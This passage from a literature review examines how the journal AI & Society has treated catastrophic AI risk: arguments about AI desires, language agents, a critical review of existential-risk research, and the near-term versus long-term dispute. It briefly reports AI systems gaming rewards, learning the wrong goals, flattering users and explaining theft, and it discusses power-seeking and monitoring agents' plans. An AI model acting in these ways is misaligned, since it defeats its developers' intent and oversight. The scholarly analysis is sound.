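They start from a standard philosophical account of action, in which an agent needs beliefs about how the world is and desires about how it should be. They compare beliefs to a map and desires to destinations, and argue that a better map doesn't supply a destination. They call a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many different situations. A hungry rabbit that sees salad forms a new desire to eat it. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for board games, wants only to arrange pieces into a winning position. If it wanted to win chess matches in general, it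 would try to persuade people to play.

The central claim is that an agent can learn new beliefs from the world but can derive new desires only from those it already has, and the derived desires are never more productive than their source. AlphaZero can derive a wish to move a pawn from its wish for a winning position, but it can never derive a wish to make paper clips. However clever it becomes, it stays a specialist unless something outside it, such as a programmer or natural selection, gives it new desires.

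Jebari and Lundborg separate this from a second scenario, in which developers build a general agent without realising it. Their example is Iron Ore AI, a machine of low intelligence told to produce pig iron. As it becomes more intelligent, it learns that there is ore under people's homes. They think nobody is likely to build such a machine by mistake, but leave the full argument for another occasion.

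The strongest reply is *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on artificial superintelligence*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. It argues that if desires come only from earlier desires, an AI must get its first one from training. A system that learns to play the game StarCraft starts with no desires and ends up wanting to win because the training algorithm has changed its parameters. If the algorithm counts as part of the AI, the AI has acquired a desire from within. If it counts as outside, Jebari and Lundborg's argument still holds but no longer rules out much, since training in a sufficiently complex environment could produce a general agent.

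Language models support the reply. Developers first train them on a narrow task, predicting the next word of a text, and with further training the same models can act as agents in many settings. A commenter on the post suggested that GPT-3, an early language model, might learn to imitate agents because people wrote its training text. Companies now build general agency into AI on purpose, though *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* also drew on the economist Robin Hanson's view that developers were unlikely to do so. AlphaZero still won't become a general agent by playing more chess, but hardly any current worry about AI depends on it doing so.

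### Language agents

*Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) argues that one popular design for AI agents is much safer than the alternatives. *AI & Society* published the paper online in August 2023 and in print in 2025, the same year as Dung's. These two papers, the journal's strongest recent ones on catastrophic risk from AI, reach opposite conclusions.

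A language agent is a program built around a large language model. It stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences in files and uses the model to decide what to do next. In Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023, each character started with a written backstory and recorded its experiences in a "memory stream". The model scored the memories for importance, drew general conclusions from them and wrote a plan for each day.

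Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim that this design eases three problems with trained AI.

The first problem is that developers often reward the wrong thing. Researchers who wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and the robot learned to turn the brick over instead. The second is that a system can learn the wrong goal even from the right reward. In one experiment, an AI had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and it could collect shields to protect itself from attack. When researchers moved it to a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields. The third is that nobody can easily read the reasons for a decision from a neural network's parameters.

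The developer of a language agent writes its goal in words. The agent can tell the goal from the means because its instructions can state the difference, and people can read its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that AGI, if it arrives, has about a 10% chance of causing catastrophe through loss of control. Carlsmith multiplied four probabilities: 0.4 that safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI, 0.65 that some systems then seek power, 0.4 that they go on to disempower humanity, and 0.95 that this is an existential catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents should lower the total about tenfold. Dividing the first and third probabilities by three would lower it almost that much.

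The design's weak point is the model at its centre, a trained network with the problems the design is meant to solve. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves report that models trained on human approval tend to tell users what they want to hear, and that InstructGPT, a model trained to be helpful and harmless, explained how to steal without getting caught. Even if a file states a harmless goal, the model that interprets it may have learned a different one. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of their paper also asked about attacks on the underlying model, and about what happens when the world changes in ways its training did not cover.

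Their forecast about design has been fairly accurate, since many current AI agents plan in text and keep notes in files. But developers now also train the underlying models by rewarding them for completing tasks, so they again risk rewarding the wrong thing. Readable plans still help anyone monitoring an agent if the plans reflect what drives its behavior, but they would have to do so nearly always to achieve a tenfold reduction.

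In a separate objection, a critic named Yum argues that aligned AI is more useful to malicious people. Kirk-Giannini replies that the original claim was only about humans losing control of AI. This reply answers the charge of error but leaves open whether language agents lower the overall risk.

The shield experiment also supports Dung's third premise, because it shows how easily training produces the wrong goal, but it weakens his defence of the fourth. He concedes that an AI with many competing drives, as people have, might not seek power, but argues that current training methods seem to give a system one clear final goal, set by its reward. The AI in the shield experiment had picked up a second goal that its reward did not specify.

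### The Bareis review

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed research on existential risk from AI for the journal *AI and Ethics* and were unimpressed by it. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science for papers that combined AI with phrases such as "existential risk" or "human extinction", or that mentioned "rogue AI". They found 233 records, removed 45 duplicates, cut the rest to 110 after reading the abstracts, and dropped another 29 after reading the full texts. At least two of the three authors read each of the remaining 81 papers.

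They complain that these papers rest on assumptions nobody has defended. Many authors measure AI against humans, often by its results in games and benchmarks, and some simply assume that it will become conscious. Others calculate the probability of events that nobody knows how to predict, which makes guesses look precise. Almost none of the papers, they say, discuss the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that AI depends on. They call these scenarios "wishful worries", a borrowed term, and want policymakers to give more attention to how companies and governments use AI now.

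*Full list of literature corpus* (2025), released separately from the review, names the 81 papers. The review cites six papers from *AI & Society*, including Dung's, Jebari and Lundborg's, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's. These citations don't show how many of the 81 came from the journal, because the references mix reviewed papers with background reading.

Some of the criticism fairly applies to these papers. Dung projects computing power over 75 years but says little about energy or chip supply. Carlsmith's four probabilities and the tenfold reduction are personal judgements.

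But a defender could fairly object that Bareis and colleagues say "many" papers or a "considerable proportion" make a given mistake, without saying how many of the 81 do. Their search also favoured the result because it would miss a critic who writes about corporate power without mentioning extinction. They acknowledge that critical work seems to be published elsewhere.

Some of their examples don't fit. They list Dung among writers who link AI to consciousness, autonomy or similar mental states, but he defines AI by its ability to achieve goals. They cite Jebari and Lundborg to show how popular the Turing test is, but the preprint of that paper mentions Turing only as someone who predicted machines cleverer than people. They also report that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini put the risk at about 0.05%. A tenfold cut from 10% would be 1%, so the 0.05% may come from one of the worked examples in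 Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper.

The charge that this literature ignores social conditions is the least convincing when applied to *AI & Society*. Dung's second premise is about commercial and military incentives, and the race model, which the review does not cite, is entirely about competition between developers. The review also advises readers to ask whether authors have an interest in drawing attention to AI. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were fellows at the Center for AI Safety, which organised a public statement ranking extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But they argued that the risk was lower than others thought.

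## How has it treated the dispute between near-term and long-term concerns?

Scholars who fear that AI could cause human extinction have long competed for attention with those who study the harm it already does. *AI & Society* has published attempts to settle this dispute and studies of what people say in it. The fullest attempt is Baum's *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

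### Presentists and futurists

Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, calls the two sides presentists and futurists. Presentists want attention on existing and near-term AI, while futurists want it on AI that could radically transform the world, such as superintelligence. He admits he is generalising, since some people want attention on both.

He traces the futurists to early AI researchers such as Minsky and I. J. Good, who warned in 1965 that machines might improve themselves until they far surpassed human intelligence. When predictions of human-level AI failed, the field went through a quiet period known as the "AI winter", and most researchers became the first presentists by turning to programs for particular tasks.

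The dispute grew after 2014, when deep learning was producing impressive results and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* led people to take the futurists seriously. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in the *New York Times* in 2016 that talk of superintelligence distracted people from software that already discriminated at work, at home and in the courts. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared such concerns to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

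Baum thinks the two sides misunderstand each other because they have different motives. Some futurists want to build a general intelligence and accept that their work may have no practical use for years. Others are motivated by ethics. They reason that if all lives count equally, future lives count too, and there could be far more of them. AI matters to these futurists only because it might change the course of civilisation, so they weigh it against nuclear war and global warming, and hardly at all against biased software.

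He acknowledges how harsh this can seem. One of Crawford's examples was software that led to longer prison sentences for African-Americans, and a futurist could rank that harm below the risk from a machine that may never exist. Yet the futurist and the opponent of racial bias both appeal to the principle that people count equally.

Most presentists, in his account, are researchers who want to work on systems they can test. They regard speculation about distant AI as outside normal science, and some fear that it will damage the field's respectability or start another cycle of hype and disappointment. Many also leave social effects to others. Those who address social questions choose the ones current AI raises, and they find a ready audience because voters and politicians also care most about the near term.

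### A new dividing line

Baum would replace the division between presentists and futurists with one between "intellectualists," who want to develop AI for its own sake, and "societalists," who want to develop it for the benefit of society. Both groups include presentists and futurists. He sides with the societalists because he thinks everyone has a duty to help society, and he proposes three tasks they could share.

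One is to make it normal for AI researchers to care about the effects of their work. He would begin with near-term issues, because they are easier to win support for. If the norm lasts, researchers will apply it to advanced AI once that becomes near-term, and some may start to think about future generations, as many futurists once did.

Another is technical research that would make any AI safer. His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Dario Amodei and colleagues described ways that AI systems could do unintended harm. They wrote about near-term systems, but Amodei said in an interview that the problems applied equally to later ones and that people on both sides had praised the paper.

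The last task is policy, where lawyers and officials who deal with self-driving cars learn things they will need for more powerful systems. Baum wants more AI experts in government, though he concedes they would have to give up much higher pay. He also suggests that general rules, such as a duty to choose the design that benefits society more, could still apply as the technology changes.

That suggestion shows the limits of the plan, because a general rule leaves open what counts as beneficial, which is what presentists and futurists disagree about. A funder with one grant must still choose between an audit of sentencing software and a study of how an AI might deceive its developers. Baum expects such disagreements to continue, as they do in ordinary politics, and asks only that the two sides cooperate where they can.

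The new division also puts opponents in the same category. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström 2024) describes a third camp, the accelerationists, who include the investor Marc Andreessen. They think the main danger is that caution and regulation will delay the benefits of AI. They count as societalists because they say they want AI for society's sake, but they oppose nearly everything that worried presentists and futurists ask for. A company that develops AI mainly for profit fits neither of Baum's categories, so his division suits academic computer science better than it suits the industry that now builds the most powerful systems.

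### Rules and motives

In an earlier Open Forum paper, *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, Baum (2017) asked how to change what AI researchers want. He started from the premise that a safe design achieves nothing unless developers choose to use it. He thought AI researchers at the time cared mainly about capability.

Most proposals relied on what he calls extrinsic measures, which outsiders impose. Constraints require or forbid certain designs, and incentives reward or penalise them. Both assume that developers would otherwise choose badly, so somebody has to check compliance and punish violations. Penalties are also weaker when an AI could be catastrophic, because no fine could make up for the damage and there might be nobody left to collect it. Regulators would therefore have to act before such a system was running.

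Intrinsic measures aim to make developers want beneficial AI. Advocates can build social norms within research communities, send messengers whom researchers respect, frame the message appealingly, or stigmatize harmful work. Baum found little research on doing this in AI, so he borrowed examples from other fields, such as environmental protection.

He argues that whether rules work also depends on people's motives. Laws that require dog owners to clean up after their pets need almost no enforcement, because most owners accept them. But some people think a constitutional ban on burning the American flag would lead to more flag burning, in protest. An AI rule that researchers resented might backfire in the same way.

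Neither example is strong evidence about AI. The United States has never adopted the flag amendment, so the backlash is a guess. Cleaning up after a dog takes almost no effort, and neighbours can see who doesn't do it. A safety rule may delay a company by months, and outsiders can't easily see what happens inside the company. The examples show how resentment could defeat a rule, but not how often it does.

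Competition is a bigger difficulty. Norms that made developers less hostile to each other would lower the risk in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model. But a careful laboratory still can't rely on the others being careful, and a rule binding them all could provide that assurance. Baum is right that rules work better when people accept them, but researchers may find it easier to act on good motives when a rule protects them from less scrupulous competitors.

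### What the labels run together

Both of Baum's papers depend on a distinction between near-term and long-term AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, a conference paper that discusses his factions directly, argue that these words combine four separate questions:

| Question | "Near-term" usually means | "Long-term" usually means |
|---|---|---|
| How capable is the AI? | Current systems | Much more advanced systems |
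| When do the effects occur? | Now or soon | Far in the future |
| How certain are they? | Fairly well understood | Speculative |
| How extreme are they? | Any scale | Very large |

A concern can be near-term in some respects and long-term in others, and each respect is a matter of degree. Today's software could have effects that last for generations, for example by making inequality permanent or by changing what people expect to keep private. Prunkl and Whittlestone think scholars have neglected such cases because they belong to neither camp. This weakens one of Baum's examples. He allowed that present racial bias might have little long-term effect, but a longtermist would need evidence of that before giving it a low priority.

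The labels also lead people to argue against positions that nobody holds. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superintelligence soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on it coming soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and feasible it is to work on the problem now.

Some disagreements remain even when the terms are clear. People differ on whether they owe more to those alive today or to the worst off, and on how quickly AI will advance. Prunkl and Whittlestone want researchers to state such beliefs openly, which would make the debate more honest but might not reduce the disagreement.

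Events have since made the labels even less useful. Häggström wants to drop "long-term" because many leading experts expect AI to become powerful enough to threaten humanity within years. Dung's paper in *AI & Society*, which is about human extinction, has "near-term" in its title.

The change is also a test of Baum's hope that concern for society would carry over as advanced AI came closer. Many people who worked on current harms remained concerned about society but did not extend that concern to the risks of advanced AI. After the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, both in 2023, they complained that such warnings distracted from current harms.

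### Does fear of extinction crowd out other concerns?

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses the term "distraction argument" for the complaint that unlikely disasters draw limited money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is harming now, many of them from marginalised groups. On this argument, justice for them has to wait until someone has dealt with a speculative threat.

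The argument depends on the total amount of attention being fixed. Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, points out that it could grow. News about extinction might make people take AI's social effects more seriously, and some of that new interest might go to bias or privacy. Whether these topics would gain more attention than they lose is an empirical question.

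He cites two early attempts to answer it. Erich Grunewald looked at several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics after the publicity of spring 2023, and found that they had risen substantially by the end of the year. But ChatGPT was spreading at the same time and could have caused the rise on its own. In an experiment by Daniel Friedrich, people who read about AI safety concerns became more supportive of work on problems in AI ethics. AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in which the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported that stories about existential risk do not distract the public from immediate harms.

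These results are evidence against the distraction argument as a claim about public opinion. They are less informative about grants, jobs and officials' time, where giving more to one project can more easily leave less for another.

Two studies in *AI & Society* help explain how the public could hear so much about extinction and still worry about other things. The earlier one, from 2020, used Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 to find when people began associating AI with risk. The association became significant only after the last quarter of 2014, and it was mostly about existential risk. The researchers concluded that experts' public statements, rather than any accident, had prompted it. In December 2014, for instance, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end humanity.

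Galanos, in *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, notes that Hawking and Elon Musk popularised doomsday scenarios with little or no knowledge of AI programming, so "experts" is too strong a word for them. The Twitter researchers acknowledged that they had not analysed the network of users through which the message spread, so their evidence for who caused the change is mostly when it happened.

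The later study, *Balancing risks and benefits* (Kouloukoui, de Marcellis-Warin and Warin, 2025), combined surveys of 1,013 people in 2018 and 1,000 in 2021 with about 7.5 million tweets from the same period. People were steadily concerned about risks such as the dehumanisation of services (86%). The study focused on privacy, cybersecurity, trust in government and the acceptance of online devices, so its results can't be used to rank these worries against extinction. They do show that everyday concerns remained strong several years after the warnings of 2014.

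### Scholars who take AGI seriously

A discourse analysis that the journal published in 2021 found disagreements within the academic literature on the ethics of AGI. It drew on 2019 searches of two databases, Engineering Village to represent computer scientists and engineers (the "technicians") and PhilPapers to represent philosophers and scholars in neighbouring fields. The final sample contained 81 articles and books, with 38 from Engineering Village, 39 from PhilPapers and 4 from both. The author read them closely and derived the categories from the texts.

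Both groups treated existential risk as the central issue and accepted strong duties to future generations. They also agreed that nobody understands consciousness well enough to say what it would mean for an AGI's responsibilities or its capacity to suffer. They differed on three subjects:

| Subject | Technicians | Philosophers and neighbouring fields |
|---|---|---|
| Who should govern AGI | More authority for technical experts | More democratic participation |
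| How it should decide what is right | More use of rules and duties, with doubts about their limits | More worried that it would exploit or ignore rules |
| Whether it could discover moral facts | More inclined to think so | More sceptical, and wary of asking it to try |

The result in the middle row surprised the author, who had expected engineers to judge actions by their consequences and philosophers to prefer duties. The paper suggests that engineers trust rules because computers run on them. Both groups criticised utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness, partly because nobody could reliably calculate the consequences of an AGI's actions.

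The groups are less distinct than these results suggest. The author sorted papers by database, not by the writer's training, so work by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and by Stuart Armstrong appears as evidence for both sides. The agreement on existential risk also comes partly from the search, which required terms such as "AGI" or "superintelligence" that a presentist who thinks AGI isn't worth discussing would rarely use. The study is therefore better evidence about disagreements among Baum's futurists than about their dispute with presentists.

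### Longtermism and effective altruism

The duty to future generations is the basis of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Longtermism grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. The movement is also a major source of funding for work on AI risk. Baum sets out the longtermist argument without using the name. He considers the argument philosophically rigorous but notes that not everyone accepts it.

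For example, suppose that humanity's survival would allow 800 billion people to live after the roughly eight billion alive today, and that some policy would cut the chance of extinction by one in a thousand. On average, the policy would save eight million people now alive and make possible 800 million future lives. A longtermist who values each present and future life equally will give the future lives a hundred times as much weight in total.

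Critics can object that large enough numbers make almost anything look urgent. Baum writes that futurists consider an AI takeover worth attention if its probability is above zero. Taken literally, that standard would apply to any catastrophe someone could imagine, and people who are suffering now would get very low priority. The doubts about calculation in the discourse analysis apply here too, since a small error in a tiny probability can change the answer completely.

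Advocates reply, with good reason, that the case for working on AI risk doesn't depend on tiny probabilities or future people. Saving eight million living people would justify a great deal of effort by itself, and many researchers put the risk far above one in a thousand. Häggström still accepts the longtermist argument but has become reluctant to use it in public. He thinks talk of people who may live millions of years from now makes the danger sound less urgent, even though his readers and their families are also at risk.

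Longtermism still matters for deciding which disasters to prevent first. If only living people count, a war that killed 99% of them would be almost as bad as extinction. For a longtermist, extinction would be far worse, because it would also prevent all future lives. Presentists and futurists could therefore agree that AI is dangerous and still disagree about how to spend a safety budget.

Other critics attack the movement's history. Outside the journal, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) group effective altruism and longtermism with other futuristic movements that they connect with eugenics. In a podcast interview the same year, Torres argued that AI safety and accelerationism both grew out of these movements, so that even advocates of a slowdown will join the race towards superintelligence once they think alignment is solved. Häggström concedes that the heads of leading companies have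 signed warnings about extinction and continued to race. But he accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton unfairly by omitting his statement that bias and discrimination also needed urgent attention.

An idea's origins don't show whether it is true, so this criticism doesn't rebut the arguments about AI takeover. It is more persuasive as a reason to ask who chooses which research gets funded. Effective altruists should be able to answer that question wherever their ideas came from.

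### The quarrel in 2026

The two research fields, now usually called AI ethics and AI safety, have become more alike. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety, all collected by July 2025. They used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and measured how similar the two fields were each year. The similarity rose over time, mainly because safety papers became more like ethics papers.

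One of the authors then sorted the papers by the risks they addressed. Ethics researchers wrote most about discrimination, and safety researchers about badly specified systems and the lack of monitoring. But both fields studied opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. This overlap supports Baum's prediction that some technical and policy work would serve both sides.

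Similar language is weaker evidence that AI ethics and AI safety researchers are not in conflict. Both fields now study language models, so they would share vocabulary even if their members disagreed about everything else, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that researchers' use of AI writing tools may have made abstracts sound alike. The fields can also study the same subject with different aims. Ethics researchers often want explanations that help someone challenge a decision, whereas safety researchers want to understand and control the model itself. The comparison also takes its ethics papers only from the two conferences, so it leaves out journals such as *AI & Society*.

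Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend "critical bridging", in which the two sides work on shared problems and openly state their remaining disagreements. This is close to Baum's plan, but without his new factions. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that more scholars who work in both fields are trying to close the gap. But *Measuring the Machine* (2026) still describes the debate as "rife" on social media and at conferences, and some opponents have made public bets against each other.
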